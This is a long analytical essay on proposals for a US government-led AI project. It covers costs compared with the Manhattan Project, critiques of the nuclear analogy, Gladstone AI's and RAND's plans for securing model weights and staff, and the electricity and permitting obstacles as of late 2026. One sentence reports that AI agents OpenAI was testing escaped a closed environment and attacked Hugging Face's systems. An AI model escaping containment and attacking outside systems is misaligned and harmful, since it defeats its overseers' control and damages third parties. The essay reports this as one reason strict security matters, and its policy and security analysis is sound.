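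The Manhattan Project's share of GDP shows the size of the national effort better than its cost in inflation-adjusted dollars. At its peak the project took about 0.4% of GDP, which Epoch AI converted to $122 billion in the economy of mid-2025. The economy has grown since then, and at a GDP of $32 trillion the same share would be $128 billion. By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results.

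| Annual spending | Share of US GDP | In the mid-2025 economy |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Four companies' plans for 2026 | 2.4% | $725 billion |

The four companies planned to spend about six times what a new Manhattan Project would cost at the original's peak share. The project's budget would be smaller than the average company's, which was about $181 billion. This comparison overstates the gap, because the companies' total includes warehouses, ordinary cloud services and sites abroad. But even if only a third of that total went to frontier AI, it would still be twice the project's budget.

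Congress could approve more money in an emergency. The US spent more than a third of its GDP on the military at the height of the Second World War, so 2.4% is possible if Congress is frightened enough. But money alone wouldn't produce enough chips. USCC notes that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones. If the government tried to outbid the technology companies for a limited supply, it would mostly raise the price.

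A government that wanted a clear lead would therefore have to use computing power that companies already own or have ordered. It could do this without buying the companies, by renting their data centres, putting its orders ahead of theirs or directing them to pool their equipment. The Commission's two measures matter more than the programme's name because they would let a fairly small public budget redirect much larger private investment. Companies whose orders were delayed would bear much of the cost.

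Epoch AI's estimate of the largest training run a national project could carry out supports this reading. Its researchers calculated the size in two ways. First, they assumed that the government spent at Apollo's peak rate, $244 billion a year, for three years. After allowing for non-hardware costs and steady improvements in chips, they estimated that this would fund a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10^29 floating-point operations. Spending at the Manhattan Project's rate, which was half of Apollo's, would fund a run half that size.

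They then supposed that the government spent nothing extra but gathered most of the AI chips in the United States under one project. From projections of Nvidia's sales, they estimated that this would be equivalent to 27 million H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023, which could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Epoch AI's overall estimate is 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4 and two years ahead of the current trend. Pooling the chips would account for roughly one of those two years.

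These figures are close to an upper limit, because the researchers assumed ample money and political support and did not account for the higher prices that a sudden surge in demand would cause. A war over Taiwan might persuade Congress to start the project, but it could also cut off the project's supply of chips. Developers also need to run a series of smaller experiments before a huge training run, and extra chips can't remove all of that delay. The estimate dates from July 2025, and company spending has risen so fast since then that some of the predicted acceleration may happen without the government. Supplying the electricity for such a run would also cause problems.

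The government might also end up in charge because private funding dried up. In *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, a Hindustan Times columnist suggests that investors will stop funding frontier research if the labs can't sell the results, or if free Chinese models undercut their prices. In that case, he expects the national security state to absorb the most advanced work. A budget of $122 billion would then buy much more, because the government would have few rivals for chips and researchers. But it would also be taking over an industry that had just failed to show it could cover its costs.

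### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

By 2026 the comparison with nuclear weapons had spread well beyond supporters of a national project. Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to Anthropic's employees, and Sam Altman often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency when asked how to regulate AI. A Foreign Affairs article of September 2026 argues that the analogy makes control look easier than it would be. According to Minval Politika's *The Problem with the Analogy Between Nuclear Weapons and AI*, a Russian-language account of the article, inspectors can track nuclear material far better than the components of AI. States built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies build AI for use in almost every part of the economy. Dnes.bg's *Luck May Run Out*, a Bulgarian account, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt a model.

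The article also questions how well nuclear control has worked, since its success is still disputed. AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn abstract fear into lasting political support for strict controls. This is a problem for anyone planning a national AI project, because the original Manhattan Project was driven by a world war.

An opinion piece in Mint makes the simpler objection that the US government started the bomb project, ran it and understood the science, whereas with AI it would be taking over a technology that others had built. Officials could hire the people who built it, but those people can't fully explain how their models work either.

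Defenders of the analogy mostly use it to warn about danger and responsibility. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Andreas Kluth draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who studied how nuclear rivals could stumble into a war that neither wanted. Kluth compares the AI race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If he is right, a national project would make the race more dangerous, because it would publicly commit a government not to swerve. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, published by Common Dreams, argues from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence and are responsible for how they use it. Rotblat's departure shows how limited that influence is when only one scientist acts.

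The essay in War on the Rocks keeps two parts of the comparison. The first is the danger of leaving enormous decisions to a single person, whether a president with nuclear launch authority or the head of an AI company. A president at least faces more restraints than a chief executive, as Aschenbrenner also argued. The second is what the Pentagon calls "surety", the practice of keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. AI companies make money by distributing their products widely, so they have a reason to resist such strict control. They also have trouble achieving it. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

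## Gladstone AI's plan for secure sites and vetted staff

Aschenbrenner and the commissioners gave little detail on how a government project would keep its secrets. Jeremie and Edouard Harris (2025) tried to supply it in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 62-page study of how the United States could build superintelligence without China stealing or sabotaging it. The brothers founded Gladstone AI, which GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes as a four-person firm that writes reports on AI safety and briefs officials. The State Department commissioned an earlier report from the firm in 2022, so Gladstone has some interest in officials finding the subject urgent.

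The brothers spent 12 months on the work and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, lab researchers and data-centre executives. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with a team of former soldiers and intelligence professionals, who looked for ways to attack it. Most interviewees are anonymous, and the brothers redacted many passages, including several of their recommendations. That is reasonable in a public document about security, but readers have to take a lot on trust.

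Their best-supported finding is that the data centre was vulnerable to sabotage. A former soldier estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could disable a key part of it. The site's own head of security told them that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The brothers estimated that such a facility is worth $2 billion and that a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

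### Evidence of foreign spying

The brothers make much bolder claims about espionage, writing that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (by the Chinese Communist Party). Their main source is an unnamed former defence official with long counterintelligence experience. They advise the government to assume that China already knows all the American labs' algorithmic secrets, but admit they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received them.

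The public cases they cite are more modest. A Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, though OpenAI said the attempt failed. A former Google engineer stole trade secrets about AI to benefit Chinese firms. State-backed hackers obtained a key to customers' data on Microsoft's cloud servers. The brothers also link to coverage of a 2023 break-in at OpenAI, in which an intruder read employees' discussions. OpenAI said the intruder did not reach the systems that held its models.

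These cases show that Chinese spies target the industry and sometimes succeed, but none involves a foreign government taking a frontier model's weights. The brothers base their claim of such theft on lab insiders, who told them that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models. One researcher repeated a joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on all its work. A former OpenAI researcher described two serious flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the weights, and said managers had left them unfixed for months. He did not claim that anyone had stolen the weights.

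RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and neither leak was a known act of foreign espionage.

A Chinese model that nearly matches an American one may be the result of theft, good engineering or both. The brothers note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made its training more than ten times as efficient with three fairly simple techniques, which it then published. They regard Chinese labs as genuine contenders even without espionage, so perfect secrecy would not guarantee an American lead.

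### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five levels of protection for model weights. They based each level on the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
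| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Fewer people with access, a programme to detect insider threats |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | A fully isolated network, supervised access, eight independent layers of defence |

The limits on outgoing data work because the weights of frontier models fill terabytes. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a single terabyte. The experts disagreed about whether a lab could impose such a limit without seriously obstructing legitimate work.

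Level 5 would change daily work in a lab far more. Except when they were being used to serve customers, the weights would stay on a network with no outside connection. Nobody could approach them unsupervised, guards would inspect devices, and even approved staff could not carry large amounts of data out of the room. The lab would have to write its own software or get it from an extremely reliable supplier. If a critical system failed, engineers could not plug in an outside device to find the fault, because security would take priority over keeping the service running.

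RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed about the lowest levels but not the highest. Some thought level 3 would be enough to protect against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

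Algorithmic ideas are harder to guard than weights, which a lab can keep in one place. Lab researchers told the Harris brothers that a ten-minute conversation could convey an idea that makes training ten times more efficient. Aschenbrenner described efficiency as improving threefold each year, and at that rate a tenfold gain would ordinarily take a little over two years.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues set out five matching levels for protecting ideas. The lower levels mostly extend good company practice. The top two could require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. A government worried only about stolen weights could therefore concentrate on servers and the few people who handle them. It would have reason to restrict the lives of researchers in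 general only if it also wanted to keep their ideas secret.

### Where the developers stood in 2025 and 2026

Leading developers have published little about where they stand on RAND's scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new protections should stop most thieves, but it excluded states and sophisticated insiders from that claim. That puts its target at about level 3 or slightly below. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended protection from about level 2 to level 4, depending on what a model could do. The company did not say it had reached these goals.

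The evidence was not much clearer in 2026. In February Anthropic, citing RAND's verdict, gave level 5 security as an example of a safeguard that a company might be unable to achieve alone. In July Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote only that most frontier developers "might already" be taking the lower-level measures to protect their ideas. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says that some researchers still kept model weights on their laptops.

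The people the Harris brothers interviewed thought the labs had improved somewhat but were still far from ready. A former cyber operative described current computing clusters as "not even close to being close" to level 5. A security expert who often works with the labs expected the next generation of models to need level 4, and thought reaching it would take at least 18 months to two years.

### Why the Harris brothers want to build from scratch

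Those delays are the brothers' main reason for wanting security designed in from the start. A data centre can take well over a year to build, and designers finalise chips long before they go into use. Several teams are studying whether an existing data centre could reach the necessary standard, and their preliminary answer is no. A government that waited until AI was obviously a weapon would have to delay the work or do it at an insecure site. In April 2025 the brothers thought construction might have to begin within months.

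*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a later effort to define level 5, supports them on this point. It was drafted with frontier labs and government partners, and it begins with the requirements that take years to plan, such as buildings and hardware. It leaves many other controls for future revisions.

The brothers would put new data centres far from cities, where outsiders are easier to notice and an attack would harm fewer people. Designers would keep servers away from the building's walls and shield them so that nobody outside could pick up useful signals. Former special forces soldiers would review the plans. The brothers suggest starting with one chip or a group of eight, letting experts attack it, and fixing the weaknesses they find before building anything larger. They expect some prototypes to fail.

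Gladstone AI argues that a lab can't protect its weights from theft without also protecting its buildings from destruction. If an enemy wrecked the secure site, the researchers would have to stop work or move to a less secure one, where the weights would be easier to steal. In a footnote, Gladstone concedes that this applies only in a race. If the United States only wanted to prevent China from building superintelligence, it could lose a data centre and still keep its weights safe.

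Hardware is harder to secure because much of it comes from abroad. China makes many of the electrical components that data centres need, and one Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the world's controllers for monitoring servers. A former intelligence official told the brothers that the only guaranteed defence was to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the parts. The brothers recommend bringing as much production as possible to the United States, partly by having the government promise to buy what is made there. They also want more American capacity for packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. A planned Arizona plant would have only about a tenth of the capacity that TSMC is aiming for in 2028.

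All this would take years. The brothers admit that some of it wouldn't matter if superintelligence arrived within two years, because the United States probably has enough chips already. If superintelligence is decades away, they say, the money wouldn't be wasted, because companies could use the extra chips and power for ordinary AI services. That is a good argument for buying chips but a weaker one for putting up shielded buildings in remote places, which ordinary customers don't need.

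### Staff and chain of command

Staff would face detailed questions about their relatives and travel, continuous monitoring of their communications, and inspections of their personal phones and laptops. The brothers consider the government's normal clearance process too slow, and too narrow because it ignores much publicly available information. They propose relying partly on private background checks, with an executive order allowing labs to hire and dismiss people based on the results.

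The brothers say most of the specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. So they propose a partnership in which the companies do the research and a government department, probably the Department of Energy, supervises security and the chain of command. Investors would earn returns from some of the project's products, and the government would pay for the security and oversight that investors have little reason to fund.

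The brothers' proposed chain of command borrows from the control of nuclear weapons. Major decisions would need several independent approvals, officials would check for signs of bribery or coercion, and elected leaders would have ultimate authority. Overseers would speak directly to researchers, who would have a duty to report problems. If an AI system became persuasive enough to manipulate people, nobody would be allowed to use it alone.

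Gladstone AI leaves open how many people should approve a major decision and which decisions count as major. It wants these arrangements in place before they are needed, because a small group in control of superintelligence might be able to escape any restraint imposed later. But it also says security requires keeping that group small.

### What vetting and isolation would cost

Strict vetting could exclude a large share of the people who know how to build frontier AI. A senior researcher at a leading lab told the brothers that "well over 50%" of frontier lab researchers were foreign-born and that a fairly high proportion were Chinese nationals. This is one person's estimate, and the foreign-born include naturalised citizens, who can hold clearances. A broader count by the think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first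 degree in China, slightly more than the 37% who had earned theirs in the United States.

Harris and Harris acknowledge a trade-off between security and talent. They would keep some foreign researchers by expanding Limited Access Authorization, a scheme that helps the national laboratories employ people from abroad. But they say that Chinese intelligence puts pressure on people of Chinese descent, including some American citizens, through relatives in China. A citizenship test would miss the citizens under this pressure, while a test based on family ties would cast suspicion on many loyal people. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics accused it of casting suspicion on loyal academics. The brothers mention constitutional obstacles without saying how to overcome them. The difficulty became more concrete in 2026, when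 the government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models.

Vetting also takes time. In early 2025, a first top-secret clearance took roughly eight months, according to official figures. Private checks might be faster, but speed could make them less reliable. Even careful vetting can fail, as the wartime spies at Los Alamos showed.

Some researchers would refuse to leave San Francisco for a remote site under constant surveillance. The brothers reply that many see their work as a calling and would rather accept the inconvenience than be left behind. This is plausible for some, but they offer no survey showing how many. Those who refused, or failed the vetting, could take their knowledge to another employer. The brothers say the government has powers that could help in such cases, but they redact the description, so readers can't tell whether they mean generous contracts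 or legal restrictions on where a person may work.

Gladstone AI concedes that these measures would slow research, and it considers falling behind China just as bad as having China steal the research. It proposes funding tools that make secure work less cumbersome, with prototypes ready within 12 months. It doesn't estimate how much time the tools would save, so nobody can say whether the project would gain more from keeping its secrets than it would lose by working more slowly.

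Isolation would also reduce outside scrutiny. The brothers promise as much transparency as possible and suggest that democratic oversight would make an American project more credible than a Chinese one. But they favour remote sites partly because local records and freedom-of-information requests could reveal sensitive details. Journalists and outside researchers use the same records to find mistakes. Internal overseers could replace some of this scrutiny, but they would depend on the project for access and usually could not publish what they found.

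A single site would also give an enemy a single target. Everyone the brothers consulted agreed that the project's energy use would make it impossible to hide. They considered spreading the work over several sites, but intelligence specialists told them that the links between distant sites would be too vulnerable. They argue that no site can be perfectly secure, so the government should make attacks traceable and threaten to retaliate. They add that sabotage is just as likely if private companies continue as they are. A rival might still see a declared government project as a greater threat than several competing companies.

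Nathan Labenz, who interviewed the brothers for The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, accepts much of their evidence. But he thinks the number of weaknesses, the damage to American values and the concentration of power are reasons to avoid a national project and try to rebuild trust with China instead. The brothers reply that people who have dealt with China think no agreement is possible under present conditions, because neither side has the hardware to verify one.

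### Securing the weights where they are

The government could improve security without moving or nationalising the labs, and the brothers recommend many of the measures for doing so whether or not a project goes ahead. Intelligence agencies would tell the labs about current threats, and the National Security Agency would help them find and repair weaknesses. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), a think tank, proposed that the government use its lending powers under the Defense Production Act to speed up permits for data centres in return for stronger security. Companies would keep their staff and sites, and faster permits would give them a commercial reason to cooperate.

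RAND describes ways to protect weights inside an ordinary company. Staff can use a model through a restricted program that doesn't let them copy the weights. Chips can also keep the weights encrypted during use, which is called confidential computing. The experts overwhelmingly supported this method, although it wasn't ready for large-scale use in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could probably reach their third level, which includes sorting information by sensitivity and monitoring insider risks, and still be recognisable as a company.

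Level 5, the top level, is harder to reconcile with business because customers need to reach a model over the internet, and RAND found no standard way to defend a connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND recommends developing specialised hardware that would let customers use a model without exposing its weights. Until that hardware exists, a developer seeking level 5 protection would have to stop selling access to its best model, whether the company was public or private.

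## Federal land and emergency powers to supply electricity

A guarded site for training frontier models would need an enormous supply of electricity in one place. Developers train their largest models on chips that sit close together and constantly exchange results, which makes the work hard to spread across the country. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) predicts that a single training run will need a 5-gigawatt data centre in 2028, more than the largest American nuclear power station can supply. Inference, which means running a finished model for customers, is easier to spread over many smaller sites.

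Waiting for a power connection is a bigger obstacle than the price of electricity. IFP calculated in early 2025 that building a data centre cost about $45,000 for each H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over the chip's four-year life, while electricity for the chip cost about $550 a year. A company can therefore afford to pay well above the usual price for power, but it loses a great deal of money if its chips sit idle until they are connected.

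Anthropic expects a frontier data centre to take 18 to 24 months to build, but connecting a new power station to the grid typically takes four to six years, and a new transmission line takes more than ten on average. State and local officials control zoning and most power lines, and each utility or regional grid operator sets its own rules for connections. Developers need most of these approvals before they can start construction, so Anthropic calculated that a site opening in 2028 would need them by 2026. A company can avoid part of the wait by generating its own power, but IFP reported that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had sold out beyond 2030. A president who wanted a huge training site quickly would have to bypass some of these authorities and push ahead of other customers, so plans for national control usually include a programme to supply power.

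### How much electricity 50 gigawatts is

Anthropic says the American AI industry will need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. It expects a handful of companies to need about 5 gigawatts each for their most advanced training runs, or 20 to 25 gigawatts in total, and notes that many experts expect inference to use at least as much again. Outside forecasts vary widely. A 2023 forecast put AI data centres at 14 to 19 gigawatts worldwide in 2028, while a 2025 RAND projection put them at 117 gigawatts.

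A gigawatt measures how fast a site uses electricity, and a terawatt-hour measures how much it uses over time. AI sites drawing 50 gigawatts for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 438 terawatt-hours, about a tenth of the roughly 4,400 terawatt-hours that American power stations generated in 2025. The International Energy Agency estimated that all the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, and the total for 2025 was probably between 450 and 500, so American AI alone would need nearly as much as they all used that year. Actual use would be somewhat lower, because chips don't run at full capacity all year. If the sites averaged 80% of their capacity, the rate IFP assumes for a chip, they would use about 350 terawatt-hours.

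Anthropic points out that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States. Much of this was wind and solar, which produce their full output only part of the time, so the figure overstates how much steady power China gained. Anthropic attributes China's speed partly to officials who approve construction within three to six months and often skirt environmental reviews, an approach it says the United States should not copy.

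### What the 2025 plans asked the government to do

OpenAI (2025) sent its proposals to the Energy Department in May, and Anthropic published its own in July. Both companies would benefit from their proposals, since faster permits and public money would help them build data centres. IFP doesn't build data centres, but its plan would give the companies even more help.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | IFP |
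|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Lease Defense and Energy Department sites | Offer predictable, simple leases | Create "special compute zones" of at least 5 gigawatts |
| Permits | Study environmental effects in advance; bypass state approval of some power lines | Set deadlines for decisions; exclude repeat projects from full review | Waive federal reviews; possibly override state and local rules |
| Money | Guarantee purchases of grid equipment; guarantee loans | Offer tax incentives and competitive electricity tariffs | Offer loans and purchase agreements |
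| Emergency powers | Order utilities to connect sites, as a last resort | Grant emergency exemptions from permit rules | Put orders for turbines and transformers first |

Federal land is attractive because a developer can build there without state or local zoning approval. The project would still need a review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before approving it. Anthropic considers this a good trade-off, because the president can speed up a federal agency's review but not a county's. Agencies could study the effects of AI data centres in general before anyone chose a site, then reuse that work. OpenAI said it would have to see the government's terms before deciding whether building on public land would be faster.

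A gas power station can take up to 20 years to pay for itself, but the AI chips it powers last about four, and their owner may then move to a site with cheaper power. Manufacturers of power equipment also hesitate to expand their factories in case the AI boom ends. Anthropic therefore suggests that the government promise to buy transformers, turbines and other equipment whenever prices fall below a set level, and keep them in reserve. This would encourage manufacturers to expand, but taxpayers would bear much of the loss if demand collapsed.

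IFP would also use public finance to support newer sources of power. It calculates that 1,500 geothermal wells, drilled in groups of three with each group producing 10 megawatts, could supply a 5-gigawatt zone by 2030. American oil and gas companies have drilled far more wells than that in five years. But nobody had yet shown that the newer kind of geothermal plant could work on this scale.

Anthropic would have the government order utilities to connect a training site only if the site needed a grid connection and had no other way to get one. It argues that the government's priority power under the Defense Production Act covers grid connections, because a connection is a service that utilities provide to customers. Another possibility is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order temporary connections in an emergency, including one caused by a sudden rise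 in demand. The secretary would have to renew the order every 90 days.

Section 202(c) is a poor basis for powering a permanent data centre. The Energy Department used it in May 2025 to keep a Michigan coal plant open past its planned closing date, on the grounds that the region might run short of power. Connecting a new training site would instead add to demand. Investors would also be reluctant to spend tens of billions of dollars on a site whose connection depended on an order that might lapse after three months.

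IFP proposes a more aggressive use of the Defense Production Act. Officials can use the Act's lending powers "without regard to the limitations of existing law". IFP thinks this phrase might let them waive environmental reviews and override state and local restrictions. It concedes, however, that federal regulations require reviews for such projects and that agencies have always done them. It also suggests classifying parts of the reviews, which would give opponents less information to use in court. Residents would then find it harder to learn how a site might affect their air and water. In return for this help, companies would have to meet government security standards, but they would still decide what to train.

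### What Washington had delivered by late 2026

The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025 and later selected four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In March 2026 it announced a fifth project at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio.

Paducah was one of the more advanced projects. WTOP's *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) describes a $100 billion campus with a 1.8-gigawatt data centre, 2 gigawatts of gas generation and 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The investment firm Brookfield will develop and run the campus, and in July it was still discussing use of the space with possible customers. The Department of Energy expected construction to finish in 2031, but a joint statement in Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project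 in Kentucky* gives 2032. The private partners will pay for the project. In *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the department predicted about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones.

At Portsmouth, a group led by the Japanese company SoftBank is planning a far larger data centre, of 10 gigawatts, with 9.2 gigawatts of gas power. Rigzone reports that Japan will provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants, and that in March the local utility was still planning the route of the transmission lines. At Savannah River, the department chose the contractor Amentum in July for a 1-gigawatt project. According to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*, the selection only allowed the department and Amentum to negotiate a lease. Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reports that by late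 August the department had gone quiet on Oak Ridge and was not accepting the proposals it had asked companies to submit.

Paducah will open at least three years too late for the 2028 training runs Anthropic had in mind, and it would be too small to host one. Portsmouth would be large enough, but it first needs more than 9 gigawatts of new gas power, and turbines are scarce.

A private project in Abilene, Texas, moved much faster and needed no federal land. It was the first campus of Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI launched in January 2025. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, reports that Oracle had delivered six of its eight buildings by September 2026, with about 618 megawatts of capacity by Epoch AI's estimate. Abilene did have a head start, because its builders were already at work when the Energy Department was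 still collecting ideas for its sites.

The government also used the Defense Production Act to finance energy projects. On 20 April 2026 President Trump signed determinations covering coal, gas, oil and the power grid. These let the Energy Department spend money that Congress had approved the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes wartime powers to fund new energy projects* (2026). Factories that make gas turbines and transformers could qualify for funding. Mondaq's *President Trump Invokes DPA Title III For Fossil Fuel And Grid Expansion* interprets the determinations as not waiving permits or environmental reviews. It also argues that financing alone is unlikely to do much for projects that also lack sites, equipment and construction capacity.

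Another security measure may have slowed construction. In August, Trump declared an emergency over foreign equipment in the power grid and authorised the Energy Department to block purchases it considers dangerous, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026). Lawyers in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* warn that complying could make projects slower and more expensive. The Harris brothers had also recommended reducing reliance on Chinese components. A government that wants secure equipment will have to accept slower construction until other factories can replace the excluded suppliers.

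### Who pays for the new power

A data centre can raise household bills in two ways. If demand grows faster than supply, the market price of electricity rises for everyone. Utilities also build new lines and power stations, then recover the cost through the rates all their customers pay.

Electricity bills were rising in 2026. TechRadar's *Tech giants sign White House pledge to not pass on data center*, citing the Energy Information Administration, reported in March that the average family's bill had risen 7% in a year. Moon (2026), in *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers*, gives an estimate that Americans would spend about 10.5% more on electricity from June to September than in the same months of 2025. These figures don't show how much data centres contributed, since fuel prices, the weather and grid repairs also affect bills.

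In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy enough power for their data centres and to pay for the necessary grid upgrades. They also agreed to pay for power they reserved but didn't use, so that other customers wouldn't have to pay for idle power stations. But POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* found no penalties, independent audits or agreed method for calculating a company's share of the costs.

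Boak and Daly (2026) report in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that 23 governors and at least 187 companies had joined the pledge by July. Trump said that bills would fall, but Boak and Daly think it is unclear whether consumers will save anything. MeriTalk's *White House Expands Pledge to Protect Consumers From AI Data Center Growth* lists some examples from the White House. In Georgia, a utility froze its base rates until 2029, which the White House said would save a typical household more than $100 a year. In Louisiana, Meta agreed to pay the full cost of connecting a data centre. These commitments are useful, but the White House hasn't shown that the pledge led to them. A trade group of corporate energy buyers said in March that the companies had already been contributing to grid costs for years.

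State regulators can make such promises binding. In November the staff of the Texas utility commission proposed a standard contract that would require large customers to pay the full cost of their connection facilities and a minimum charge based on the capacity they had reserved. *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) reports that Congress was working on its own protections in July.

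### The Texas pause and the November votes

Texas has cheap gas and plenty of land, but in 2026 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid. On 3 August he ordered an audit of every project waiting for a connection, and the grid operator, ERCOT, paused its approvals. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

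The agency resumed issuing permits by 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause on connections. Most projects in the queue therefore still couldn't draw power from the grid, even with permission to build. Abbott had lost re-election on 3 November to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

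The Texas queue is also a reason to treat demand forecasts with caution. By August, companies had asked ERCOT for more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. The head of the utility commission said much of that demand would never arrive. In September, ERCOT placed only 66.4 gigawatts of projects in its top category and excluded 302.2 gigawatts from its first group study. Companies often file requests in several places before choosing a site, so a government that built enough power stations for every request would waste a lot of money.

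On the day Abbott lost, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres. They backed new limits or requirements everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy's higher count of 44 successful restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. Some places adopted outright bans, and one Kansas measure will last ten years unless voters reverse it. Many others only set a limit, typically 25 megawatts, which is 1/200 of what a 5-gigawatt training site would use.

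Electricity costs were a major reason for the opposition. In *Midterm rout for data centers* (Capital B, 2026), an organiser in northern Florida said that voters almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. People also objected to pollution, heavy water use and their lack of influence over what companies built nearby. Generating power on site would ease the strain on the grid, but a large gas plant would worsen local pollution.

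Building on federal land would let a developer avoid many of these local limits, which is one of the main reasons it appeals to Anthropic and IFP. In Ohio, the government could go ahead at Portsmouth while towns elsewhere in the state restricted private projects. But some local obstacles would remain. At Paducah, state regulators still have to approve the power agreement, and a local group has raised questions about the project. A president who overrode such objections might save time at one site but provoke more resistance to later ones.

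### Does faster supply require control of research?

The government can lease land, speed up permits and lend money without telling a lab what to train. The Energy Department is doing this at Paducah, where it chose a developer before anyone had announced which company would use the computers. Companies also built most of the Abilene site under private management. The need for a better electricity supply is therefore a reason for public help with construction, but not for a national project.

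The best argument for combining the two comes from Anthropic's own figures. If four or five companies each need a 5-gigawatt site, they will use 20 to 25 gigawatts for training. A single project that carried out one such run at a time would need only 5, a large saving while turbines, transformers and grid connections are scarce. But it wouldn't reduce the power needed for inference, which may be half the total or more, and a project trying to beat China would probably use the spare power for a larger run.

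The legal argument for a national project is weaker. A priority order must serve national defence, and officials could justify one more easily if the data centre worked for the Pentagon. But a defence contract with a private company might be enough.

Control of electricity could become a way to control research. If federal officials decided which data centres got turbines and connections first, they could favour one lab and leave its rivals waiting for years, or demand conditions unrelated to security. IFP wants the government to attach only security duties to its help, but a later administration could use labs' dependence on that help to decide who trains frontier models.

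## The argument that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose

Supporters of a national project want guarded sites and new power stations so that the United States can build superintelligence before China does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for this race should conclude that nobody should run it. Corin Katzke works at Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, and Gideon Futerman at the University of Oxford. Their paper appeared in December 2024, a month after the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) called for a new Manhattan Project.

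The argument starts from two assumptions that supporters of a race make. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it. Military capability would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and superintelligence would also have to prevent a nuclear power from retaliating. The second assumption is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and put their own survival first. A government that didn't understand what superintelligence could do would have no reason to race.

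Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, so their case doesn't apply to someone who expects superintelligence to be less decisive. It also doesn't count against ordinary technological competition, since they think the United States could keep a general lead in AI without racing to superintelligence. It does apply to Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to give a decisive advantage and expects a Chinese rival that understands the stakes.

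### Why a race could start a war

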